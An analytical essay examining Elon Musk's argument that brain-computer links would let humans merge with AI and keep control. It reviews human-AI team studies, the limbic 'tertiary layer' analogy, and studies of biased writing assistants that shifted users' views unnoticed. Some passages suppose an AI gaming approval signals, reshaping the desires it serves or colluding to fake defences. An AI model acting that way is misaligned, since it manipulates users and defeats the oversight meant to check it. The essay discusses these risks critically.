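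Timing may be as hard to change as organisation. According to Jiang, mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume as they evolved, yet the frequencies of their main rhythms hardly changed. One possible reason is that muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals, so a larger brain still has to send commands at the same pace. Engineers might one day find a way around this, but a brain that worked hundreds of times faster would need a kind of timing that evolution never produced.

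Software has neither limit, and AI systems already run many lines of reasoning at once. If engineers attached such a system to a brain, the combination would think faster and more broadly than any human, but nearly all of the extra thinking would happen in the software. Musk expects people to feel that a solution from their AI layer is their own idea, and perhaps they would. But people can feel they solved a problem without contributing anything to the solution, so the feeling doesn't show that the brain is still worth including.

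### Do people improve stronger machines?

Chess players have been testing what people can do with a computer's help for longer than anyone else. In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a computer during play. Kasparov later wrote that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid chess without computers a month before. Access to a computer had made up for most of the difference between them. In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at managing the computers.

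People came to call such partnerships centaurs, and for some years a centaur could beat a computer playing alone. But as chess programs improved, people found fewer and fewer moves they could correct, and by the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing to the best programs. People had remained useful for perhaps two decades after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. They stopped being useful because the machines got better at chess, not because the players were slow to enter their moves.

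*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers much more than chess. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of scores). But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.39. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better."

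The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54. One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

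This matters for the Sharing premise because a superintelligence would be better than its human partner at nearly everything. A person linked to one would surely do more than a person without one, and in that sense the premise is plausible. It is much less plausible that the person would improve the AI's work. An employer, general or voter who cared only about performance would have reason to choose the AI alone over the pair.

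A faster link wouldn't obviously help the pairs that failed. People had time to read the AI's verdict on a hotel review, but they misjudged when to believe it. Some experiments in the collection gave people more information, such as the AI's confidence in its answer or an explanation of it, but neither made a significant difference.

Pairing people with AI lowered performance by 0.27 when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, but raised it by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The creative gain is based on only 34 results and might be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned each partner particular parts of the job in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than either partner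 alone, but three experiments are too few to show much.

Most of these experiments also predate the AI systems people use now. In a more recent one, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do about it. Chatbots working alone from the same descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who looked for help wherever they normally would.

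An advocate of merging could fairly claim this result as support, because much of the relevant information was lost between the person and the chatbot, in both directions. But typing speed had little to do with the loss. People left out symptoms that they didn't realise were important, and they didn't always recognise the right answer when the chatbot gave it. A device that read their unspoken worries might help with the first problem, and so might a chatbot that asked better questions. The second problem is harder to fix with a faster link.

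People remain useful when an AI can't do every part of a job. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in more patients with an AI detector than before they had it, and the detector could not have examined anyone by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that a person or an AI could not perform alone, so their average may understate what such teams can do. But such a partnership lasts only until a machine can do the missing part, and it doesn't need a link to the brain. Once the AI is better at the whole job, the person can match its performance by accepting everything it proposes, which takes almost no bandwidth.

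## Would human goals still steer a person joined to an AI?

Someone who accepts everything an AI proposes may still be in charge, provided the proposals serve that person's own goals. A landowner who signs whatever her lawyer gives her can do very well if the lawyer is loyal. The Steering premise is that merged people would be in her position, with the AI doing most of the thinking and the human still setting the direction. Musk believes this mainly because of an analogy with the brain that he has repeated with little change since 2016.

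### The tertiary layer

Musk divides the brain into two layers. One is the limbic system, a loose name for a group of structures around the inner border of the cortex that people associate with emotion and appetite. The other is the cortex, a folded outer sheet that does much of the brain's perceiving, reasoning and planning. AI would be a third, or "tertiary", layer. At the 2016 Code Conference, Musk said this digital layer "could work symbiotically with you" as the cortex does with the limbic system, ScienceAlert reported. He made the same comparison to Wait But Why a year later.

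Musk gave the fullest version in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*). He said the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy. As evidence, he said that people put enormous thought into getting sex, mostly without wanting children, and that dating apps now put gigawatts of computing power toward the same end. When Fridman asked what use people would be to a superintelligence, Musk suggested that they might be "a source of will." Desires would start in the limbic system, pass through the cortex and reach the machine. In a benign future, he said, the AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy."

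If Musk is right that the cortex serves the brain's older drives, the brain is another example of the less able directing the more able, as pensioners do with their accountants. Whether an AI would also serve those drives depends on why the cortex does.

### The three-brain story

Musk's layers derive from the work of the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who coined the term "limbic system" in 1952 (Rajmohan and Mohandas, *The limbic system*, 2007). MacLean believed that the human brain evolved in three stages: a reptilian brain for instinct, then an early mammalian brain for emotion, then a newer mammalian brain for thought. He called this the triune brain and compared its parts to three linked computers, each with its own intelligence, memory and point of view. In *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, the McGill Office for Science and Society partly blames the astronomer Carl Sagan for the theory's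 popularity.

Neuroscientists have since abandoned MacLean's triune brain model. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen criticised it in 2020, and *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) goes through its errors. All vertebrates share the same basic brain regions in different proportions; evolution did not stack new brains on top of old ones. Most of the human brain is related to a reptile's much as an elephant's trunk is related to a shorter snout, as an enlarged version and not a new organ. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* adds that the basal ganglia, which MacLean assigned to the reptilian brain, are present in the earliest jawed fish.

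The supposed layers don't divide the work as MacLean thought, either. The hippocampus is traditionally considered part of the limbic system, but its main job is memory. Fear activates the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic structures, and there is no separate fear circuit that stays inactive until it is needed. Steffen and colleagues say that researchers no longer commonly use the term "limbic system" to explain how the brain works.

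Musk told Fridman that even reptiles have the limbic elements. MacLean thought these arrived with the mammals, but Musk's claim is closer to the truth. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) explains that brain structures carried over from reptiles to mammals, changing in size and proportion. The same is true of the cortex, which is a problem for Musk's argument. The parts that became the cortex had been there all along, so no old brain ever had to adjust to a clever new part. An AI would be a new part, so the history of the brain offers no precedent for what would happen.

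### Why the cortex serves anything

Part of the analogy holds without the layers. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain by what its parts do rather than by their supposed age. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains his theory plainly. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, produces little of use at birth and gradually builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by an animal's genes and sends the learning subsystem signals that work like rewards and penalties. The learning parts of a squirrel's brain are built much like a person's. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive their colleagues because their steering subsystems reward different things.

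The steering subsystem represents very little of the world. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires will probably feel ashamed, although nothing in her hypothalamus represents a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react. Over the years, they connect ideas such as "important colleague" to instincts that evolved long before those ideas existed.

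The evidence for this is suggestive. A 2023 study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory needs a complicated built-in teacher. Other researchers have traced loneliness in mice to particular circuits in the hypothalamus. But Byrnes hasn't fully worked out the biology of the Thought Assessors, and according to Asterisk, testing them properly would probably take years of large brain-mapping projects.

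If he is broadly right, the cortex works to satisfy hunger and reduce fear because those drives have trained it throughout life, and it had no goals of its own for them to replace. The nerve fibres linking it to those drives matter because they carry the training. A connection that carried only information would not have the same effect.

Suppose surgeons joined the brains of two strangers, Ana and Ben, with a cable, so that Ana always knew exactly how hungry Ben was. She might bring him lunch out of kindness, or she might use the knowledge to charge him more for food. For Ben's hunger to motivate her as her own does, the cable would have to feed it into the circuits that reward and punish her, and making the cable faster wouldn't do that.

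An AI at the other end would be in Ana's position. A company trains the AI in a data centre, using text and tasks the company selects and rewards it designs. The AI therefore has whatever goals or habits that training produced before anyone connects it to a brain, and it receives the user's desires as more data. Asterisk also says that no current AI learns fully continuously, so its knowledge stays fixed after training. A user's disgust might change the AI's next answer, but it wouldn't reshape the AI the way years of disgust and pleasure reshape a cortex.

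The cortex also shares a body with the drives it serves. If it ignores hunger for long enough, it starves, and animals whose brains ignored hunger left few descendants. An AI in a data centre keeps running when one of its users dies, and it may be serving millions of others. A shared fate isn't enough to make one part of a body serve another, since a tumour can kill the host it depends on. But it is one of the pressures that shaped the cortex, and a data link to a person's brain doesn't put the AI under that pressure.

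In Wait But Why, Urban warns that a hacker with access to a brain implant might change someone's vote without the victim knowing. If people can't tell a hacker's thoughts from their own, they can't rely on feeling at one with an AI to know whether it is serving or steering them. Musk then couldn't defend the merger by citing his expectation that the AI would feel like part of its user even when the two disagreed.

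### Contraception, diets and appetite drugs

Even the cortex is less obedient than Musk's analogy requires, as his own example of sexual desire shows. Sexual desire exists because it led animals to reproduce, but the brain doesn't reward reproduction itself. Asterisk explains that rewards for survival and reproduction would come far too late to teach an animal anything, so evolution produced rewards for the steps along the way. People invented contraception to get the reward without reproducing, and most of them are glad to have it.

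An AI that learned to satisfy its user might do something similar. If its training rewarded signs of satisfaction, it could produce those signs without giving the user what they wanted, as a fitness coach might find it easier to make clients feel fit than to make them fit. The user would be in the position of the genes, with a clever system pursuing something that used to go along with what the user needed.

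Dieters go further than people who use contraception, because they refuse a drive outright, at least for a time. A defender of Musk could say that the cortex is still serving an old drive, such as the wish to be attractive or to avoid a heart attack, which has outweighed hunger. That may be true, but dieters still override their hunger, and they can do so because the cortex lets them imagine next summer. A planner with many conflicting drives has a lot of freedom to choose among them.

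Human planning has produced drugs that suppress appetite, so people who take them don't even have to overrule their hunger. An AI that could write to the brain might be able to turn down any drive, and some users would welcome that. Wait But Why lists the power to reduce pain among the attractions of a future implant, and many smokers would pay to lose their craving. But an assistant that can edit the desires it serves can make its job easier by replacing them with desires that take less work to satisfy.

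### Served like a cat

If the analogy held perfectly, an AI would serve people as the cortex serves hunger. Hunger makes a person want to eat, but the cortex handles the rest, such as choosing a restaurant, reading the menu and deciding how much to spend. People would likewise supply the urges, and the AI would make almost all the decisions.

Musk proposed the tertiary layer to keep people from becoming like house cats to AI, but an AI that tried to make the human limbic system happy would treat people much as a good owner treats a cat.

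People also reject many of their own drives. An alcoholic who pours out his whisky is acting against a powerful craving, and a machine that served his limbic system would order him more. Anyone who wants human goals to prevail presumably means the goals people would stand by after thinking about them, which may conflict with their cravings.

Fridman raised a version of this in the 2024 interview, pointing out that people also want to relieve suffering. "Not everybody does," Musk replied, but he accepted that people have "fairly cerebral, or higher level goals," and gave his own wish to understand the universe as an example. These goals matter most for humanity's control over its future, but his analogy covers them least well, because it treats the cortex as a means of satisfying the limbic system and not as a source of goals.

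All of this assumes that the same person survives the merger, which the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts. If she is right, any human goals that prevailed would belong to someone other than the original person.

### Which way does the influence run?

Nobody has connected a person to a superintelligence, but many people now write with software that suggests how to finish their sentences. This is a mild form of the merger Musk wants, since the software supplies a thought just as the person was about to have one.

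*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of how AI writing assistants affect opinion. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3. In the study, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant that the researchers set up to favour social media, and a third had one set up to criticise it. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue for the assistant's assigned view in any given sentence.

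Participants also moved towards their assistant's side in a survey afterwards. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The two assistants shifted opinion by only 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, but the task took just six minutes or so. Most people didn't notice the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced.

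In the experiment, GPT-3 tended to follow writers who argued strongly for one side. To stop this, Jakesch and colleagues inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, telling the model which side to take. Even then, suggestions that completed a sentence the writer had begun took the intended side only 62% of the time, compared with 86% for whole sentences. So writers influenced the model as well as being influenced by it, but the people who controlled its instructions could usually determine which side it took.

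*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and several of the same researchers, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in all. Dolan describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect. The opinions of the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion shifted too, so people can't protect themselves just by rejecting the suggestions.

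In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, again shifted people's opinions towards the position it favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote alone didn't change. The researchers told some people beforehand that the assistant was biased and others immediately afterwards, but neither made a detectable difference. About three-quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced," according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

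To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Reactive Writers* while replaying a recording of what each had just written with an opinionated assistant. The writers said that when they paused to think, a suggested sentence would interrupt them, and they would ask themselves whether they agreed with it instead of what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong." Another hadn't felt any pressure ("I have my free will, I hope") but admitted to having drifted from a neutral position.

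Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from 2023. When people saw a suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness or fake news, their odds of writing about it were 3.97 times as high. That would raise a 20% chance to about 50%. When the researchers counted only words people had composed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Part of the increase may reflect the writer's influence on the AI, because the suggestions continue whatever the writer has started. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and one group wrote more about keeping in touch with friends and family, while the other wrote more about addiction and bullying.

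Warnings do help in some settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of an opinion that most orthodox economists reject. It was less persuasive when a message beforehand said that its training had favoured sources from the other political party. This warning differed from the one about autocomplete, so the comparison is rough. Still, a debate has an obvious opponent, and people can resist if they distrust it, whereas autocomplete puts its words where the writer's own would have gone. If AI stopped feeling "other," as Musk wants, people would lose the cue to be on their guard.

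Researchers deliberately biased the AI in these experiments, and nobody knows whether the shifts last for more than a short time. Moving someone's view of fracking by half a point is also a much smaller change than replacing their goals. The more worrying result for the Steering premise is that people were poor judges of what was happening to them. They felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which suggestions they saw.

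### An AI raised by one person

Musk's best reply would be to stop relying on speed and borrow an idea from Byrnes. If the cortex is loyal because of the signals that train it, engineers could try training an AI with the same kind of signal. The AI would keep learning for decades from a single person's approval and disapproval, and a brain implant might detect approval that the person never expresses. Bashkansky's headband would turn brief annoyance into an instruction, but this implant would use the annoyance to change the AI itself. In the example of the two strangers, this would be like connecting Ben's hunger to the circuits that reward Ana.

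Nothing known rules this out, and unlike Musk's argument, it explains why a link might produce loyalty. It would even work slowly, as a good upbringing does.

The weakness of learning from approval is that people can approve of an AI that doesn't serve them well. Most people in the writing experiments thought the biased assistants were balanced and knowledgeable. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed said, "I loved the writing assistant." If those assistants had been learning from approval, they would have received high marks while changing their users' minds. An AI that learned from approval for twenty years could learn to change what a person likes, because that can be easier than doing what the person wants.

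A cortex begins with almost nothing and learns from its own body's drives, whereas this AI would already have been trained by a company, which could retrain it at any time. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) observes that people outside the main AI providers can see little of how those companies choose an assistant's behaviour or how often they change it.

The brain has a safeguard that the merged pair would lack. Byrnes's steering subsystem gets some of its information from its own senses rather than from the cortex. These include the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. So the cortex can't entirely control the evidence the steering subsystem uses to evaluate it. Byrnes also thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of separate training signals, which would be harder to satisfy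 with a trick than a single feeling of approval. By contrast, a merged person judging how an AI managed her pension would probably get most of her information from the AI.

She would do better if she had another source of information and some record of what she wanted before the AI made its first suggestion. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three autocomplete studies, keeps such a record on a small scale. He told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea began with him. The method works because he does part of his thinking away from the AI, which a permanent high-speed link would make harder.

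## Would mass merger spread power over AI?

An AI that served its user perfectly would still protect only that user. Merging would keep humanity in control only if the Access premise is also true, so that control rests with people in general and not just the few who have a link. Musk defended this premise to Wait But Why in 2017 with a comparison to Superman. He was happy with a world in which everybody came from Krypton, Superman's home planet, but thought a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would be dangerous.

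### Everyone from Krypton

Superman would have no special advantage on a planet where everyone had his powers. Urban applied this idea to AI, arguing that people who can think with an AI can also defend themselves with it, so a merged person who tried to harm millions would face millions of others with the same abilities. Urban also argued that the AI systems would have widely varied goals, so people would be less likely to lose control of all of them at once.

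Musk hoped mass merger would produce more than a stand-off. In remarks collected by organism.earth, he said that anyone who wanted a link could have one, at least "in theory," and that if billions of people did, the outcome for humanity would be "the sum of human will." He told Urban that many people would want this outcome "because it would be a function of their will."

People's choices can together produce a result that none of them wants, as when drivers create a traffic jam. Similarly, the uploaded minds in Buterin's story keep their own goals while their society drifts into poverty. Combining people's wills also requires weights, because people want incompatible things. An election gives every voter the same weight, but the weight of merged people would presumably depend on what their AI systems could do, which might be very unequal.

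Still, Musk's main worry was monopoly, and that worry is reasonable. It motivated both his remarks to Axios about democratising intelligence and his decision to help start OpenAI. In 2016, Inverse described OpenAI and the brain link as two parts of one plan. When it launched in December, OpenAI (2015) said AI should be "an extension of individual human wills." Musk and Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs would be safer than a few, and Altman promised that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted them at length in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), mainly to disagree.

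The launch statement also called for AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted this wording, and Conn (2015) reprinted it in *OpenAI Announced*. The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible," without "safely." The omission matters because giving everyone a powerful AI might not be safe.

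The Krypton argument works only if many people get their links at about the same time and their AI systems are loyal to them. It also requires that nobody can gain a decisive advantage from sheer scale, and that defence keeps up with attack.

### A million people and one company

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 units of computing power, and a million members of the public have 0.1 unit each. The public then has 100,000 units out of 1,100,000, or about 9%. If all million people got an excellent brain implant, they could instruct their AI systems faster, but they would still have only 9% of the computing power, because nobody would have built more computers or handed any over.

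A faster link could help if people were leaving some of their computing idle. If they gave instructions so slowly that half of it went unused, they would effectively have 50,000 units, just under 5% of the computing in use. A perfect link would restore their share to 9% at most. Even that gain is doubtful, because one typed sentence can keep an AI agent busy all day.

Other changes would spread power much more, and none of them requires surgery. The public would have half of the total if ten times as many people had 0.1 unit each, or if the same million people had a full unit each. A government could split the company into 20 competing firms, each with half as much computing as the public. People could also gain a say over the company's million units as voters, shareholders or regulators.

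A 9% share of computing might also give people more or less than 9% of the influence. Suppose first that extra computing brings diminishing returns, with an owner's influence growing as the square root of their computing. The company's million units give it an influence of 1,000. Each person has about 0.32, which adds up to about 316,000 for the public, or more than 99% of the total. This would favor Krypton, but the company could bring the public back down to 9% by splitting its computing among ten million separate AI agents with 0.1 unit each.

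Now suppose that scale brings increasing returns, because one brilliant system can do things that no number of mediocre ones can. If influence grows with the square of computing, the company has 100 million times as much influence as the million people put together. Pooling their computing in a single system would raise their share of the influence to about 1%. But somebody would have to run the pool, and that person could become the new Superman.

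So if power over AI depends on computing, the public can expect about 9% at most. People have other sources of influence, including votes, land and the ability to refuse to cooperate, but they have these as citizens and owners, with or without a link.

The company also has the advantage of a single plan, while a million people will have many. Buterin complained to Wiblin that people who design voting and funding systems tend to assume the participants won't collude. He proposes looking for rules that limit how much someone can gain by capturing a given number of accounts. The units in a company's data centre in effect collude on a huge scale, so such rules would be useful, but nobody has worked out how to apply them to AI systems acting in the world at large.

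Equal shares might not stay equal, either. Buterin discussed Worldcoin, an identity system that scans people's eyes to check that each account belongs to a different person. He imagined a buyer going to a village in Ghana and paying people $35 each for their identities. Poor families might likewise rent out their share of an AI because they need the money.

### Who can switch it off

Unlike Superman, whose strength is in his own body, a merged person would get their strength from what Urban called a "cloud-based customized AI system." Whoever runs the cloud could alter the model overnight, raise the price, slow the service or cut someone off. Even if the company didn't want to do any of this, a government could order it to disconnect protesters. If the computing in the example sits in the company's own buildings, the company could cut off the public's access to its 9%.

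Because of dangers like these, Buterin wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work, rather than closed companies and their investors. He added that some of the changes might be irreversible.

Open source means anyone can inspect the code, change it and share the result. A person with an open-source implant could pay an expert to check whether it reports to the manufacturer, and another firm could maintain it if the manufacturer went bankrupt. Security is a separate requirement, because attackers can read open code too. The darkest scenario in Urban's essay is a terrorist group that wins over millions of people by altering their thoughts. If a billion people had the same implant with the same flaw, one attacker might reach all of them and gain the concentrated power that mass merger is supposed to prevent. Buterin's condition therefore makes more sense if there are several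 independent designs.

An open implant would do little good if it connected its owner to a closed model, so the AI has to be open as well. Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, let other people download and run it. Buterin gave Wiblin several reasons to run a model on one's own computer: it can't disappear or suddenly change, the owner's data stays private, and the owner can adapt it to new uses. Running it this way would also remove the company's power to meter the AI or switch it off. It wouldn't guarantee that the model acts in its owner's interest, because the model would still have whatever behavior its maker had trained into it.

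The main difficulty is that, as Buterin said, these benefits apply only to models small enough to run on hardware consumers can realistically own. In December 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones, and the largest of them need far more hardware than most households have. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes how Buterin runs AI on his own machines. He warned readers not to copy his tools and assume they were secure, and called the post a starting point for "a space that desperately needs to exist." If Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, considers his own setup unfinished, most people can't yet expect to manage one for an AI wired to their brain.

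For now, people can use a very strong AI that someone else can switch off, or a weaker one that nobody else can switch off. Buterin expects laptops to run superintelligence eventually, but by then data centres will presumably run something stronger. Whether the weaker AI is good enough depends on what its owner has to defend against.

### Who gets in, and when

Some critics doubt that the public would get any kind of link to AI. In July 2026 Torres asked whether "billionaires and poor people alike", Trump supporters and the "woke" left would all be able to merge with AI, and answered, "Obviously not." Torres argued that the technology oligarchs already live in gated communities, build bunkers and dream of leaving for Mars, so they will never let the masses join them.

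Torres was writing mostly about uploading, and the evidence shows that some rich people like to live apart from everyone else, not that they would turn away customers. Their industry has supplied billions of people with phones and chatbots because that is how it makes money. Alexander argued in 2015 that it was odd to worry about the rich monopolising software, since anyone can copy it almost for free and companies already gave away products as complex as Google Search. That is a good argument about software, but computers and brain surgery are expensive.

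Torres also asked who will own the computers on which digital minds exist, which is a much harder question to answer. A company could let every person on Earth merge with AI and still own everything they used. Uploaded people would be in the worst position, because the owner of the computers could switch those people off.

Even if everyone is allowed to merge with AI, some people will do it before others. Musk guessed in 2017 that brain interfaces for people without disabilities were 8 to 10 years away, which already looks too early. Ramez Naam thought it might be 50 years before people began getting interfaces for reasons other than disability, and longer before most people had one. To reach a billion people within ten years, surgeons would have to perform about 274,000 operations a day. A device that didn't need surgery could spread much faster, as phones did, if it worked well enough to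 be worth having.

How much a head start matters depends on how AI improves. Buterin explained to Wiblin that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. An AI twice as capable as its rival will still be twice as capable after both have doubled. But if more capable systems improve at a faster rate, the ratio grows.

Suppose an AI's yearly rate of improvement is proportional to its capability, so that an AI with a capability of 1 improves by 50% in a year and one with a capability of 2 improves by 100%. After one year they are at 1.5 and 4, and after two years they are at about 2.6 and 12. The leader has gone from twice its rival's capability to more than four times. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies someone's computing power by 100. Whoever made the discovery could use the extra computing power to find the next improvements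 before anyone else.

Wiblin thought the first very superhuman AI would probably belong to a large technology company or a government, and he doubted that either would hand it out to everybody. The Krypton argument works only if the people who are ahead share while they still have an advantage. People without a link might also feel pressure to get one quickly, on whatever terms they could.

### When everyone has a weapon

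Spreading power also gives some of it to people who want to do harm. If a billion people each had a superhuman AI and one in a million wanted to commit mass murder, that would be a thousand people. Levy asked Altman and Musk about this in 2015, citing a "Dr. Evil." Altman replied that most humans are good and that their combined strength contains the bad ones. He said many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could stop a Dr. Evil who had the only AI.

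Altman's reply works when many people can stop one, as when a crowd overpowers a man with a knife, but it works much less well if one person can do irreparable damage before anyone notices. In the Axios interview where he called for the democratisation of intelligence, Musk also warned that someone could cheaply build a swarm of assassin drones with existing technology, by combining ordinary drones with small explosives and the face-recognition chip from a phone. This is a good reason to think that wide access to AI needs equally wide access to protection.

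Alexander went further. He imagined that people in the 1920s worried so much about one country monopolising the atomic bomb that they found a way to make one from Model T Ford parts and sent the instructions to every household. In his story, a bomb built slightly wrong will blow up half the world, and within a week someone makes that mistake. He was thinking more about careless people than murderers. If everyone has the latest AI designs, the most reckless person in the world decides how soon someone tries to build a superintelligence, because careful researchers who wait to test their work can't make anyone else wait.

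Alexander acknowledged that his argument depends on AI being very hard to control and improving very suddenly. He conceded that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and does what its users want. AI has improved quickly since 2015, but over years rather than weeks, and people have had time to use it and find faults. That is some evidence against the most sudden version of the scenario he feared, though progress could still speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

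How much power the public needs depends on how much defence takes relative to attack. If defending takes a tenth as much power as attacking, the public's 100,000 units, about 9% of the total, could hold off the company's million. If the ratio is reversed, even 90% would fall slightly short.

Buterin made the hopeful case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superintelligence wipes out humanity with engineered diseases. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest will be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. A defender can be weaker than the attacker overall if it is good enough at protection.

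Buterin's argument helpfully corrects the idea that the strongest AI must always win. But the second-strongest AI must be on the public's side and free to do the work. If it cooperates with the strongest one, it could quietly install filters that don't work. It will also probably belong to another large company or government, so the argument supports having several powerful AIs more than linking billions of people to weak ones.

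Disease is a hard test for defensive technology. Buterin described to Wiblin an imaginary plague that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each infected person to 18 others. He thought filters or ultraviolet light in buildings might cut that number to nine or fewer. At nine, the plague would still spread explosively, so his plan also includes wastewater testing for early detection, nasal sprays, and vaccines that small local machines could produce within days. Governments could pay for most of this now. He guessed it would cost them at most $5 billion and require no authoritarian measures.

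Wiblin put to Buterin an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argues that AI will speed up research in every direction, and that a strong enough advantage for attackers in even one of them may destroy civilisation. Buterin answered that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons beat castles, he said, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was more worried about the transition, because rapid jumps in technology tempt people to attack before the defences are ready. Wei Dai's objection is strongest for that period, since a good average across many fields helps little if the exception is a disease that kills half the population.

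### What OpenAI says about power now

Altman still wants to spread power widely, but in 2026 he and OpenAI proposed to do it without a brain implant. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a few companies will hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it "in a decentralized way." He preferred the second and said that OpenAI would resist the concentration of power. He also wanted democratic processes, not only AI companies, to settle the key decisions about AI.

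In June, Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI," meaning an AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities that each person could use as they chose. They added in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that a good future can't be one in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability." They favoured open ecosystems, public oversight and an international organisation that could help slow development when necessary.

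If OpenAI owned the million units in the computing example and rented out small portions, everyone could have a personal AGI while OpenAI kept most of the capability. We can therefore infer little about who would have power from the promise of a personal AGI. Altman wrote in April that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing and building data centres around the world so that AI would become cheap and plentiful. That would help people get access, but also make them more dependent on OpenAI unless they had good alternatives. His call for democratic decisions addresses the problem more directly, because such decisions would give people a say over the computing they don't own.

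In August Sam Altman told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future." According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he worried that people frightened of losing control of AI would trade away too much liberty for safety. His April principles had allowed for a milder version of that trade, since he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to give up "some empowerment for more resilience." In September he named the loss of control over AI and the concentration of power as the two biggest risks, as Revell reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (2026). Measures against one can worsen the other, because keeping dangerous models closed puts more power in the hands of the companies that run them, while releasing them also gives that power to people who would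 use it to do harm.

OpenAI's practice is more cautious than Altman's promise to Levy. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI had released two models with downloadable weights in 2025 but still kept its most powerful ones entirely closed. There may be good safety reasons for this. But people who use the closed models by typing can't stop OpenAI from changing or withdrawing them, and connecting their brains to the same servers wouldn't change that.

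## Would competition force people to augment, and what would happen to those who refuse?

Musk has always offered the link to anyone who wants it, but some people will refuse. They may fear brain surgery, distrust the manufacturer, object on religious grounds or like their minds as they are. They would still have to compete for jobs, customers and university places with people who accepted the link, and they could lose out long before any machine outperformed everyone.

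### Two accountants

A positional good is one whose value depends on other people not having it. A fan who stands up at a football match sees better only while the people in front stay seated. Once everyone stands, nobody sees any better than when they were all sitting, and everyone is less comfortable.

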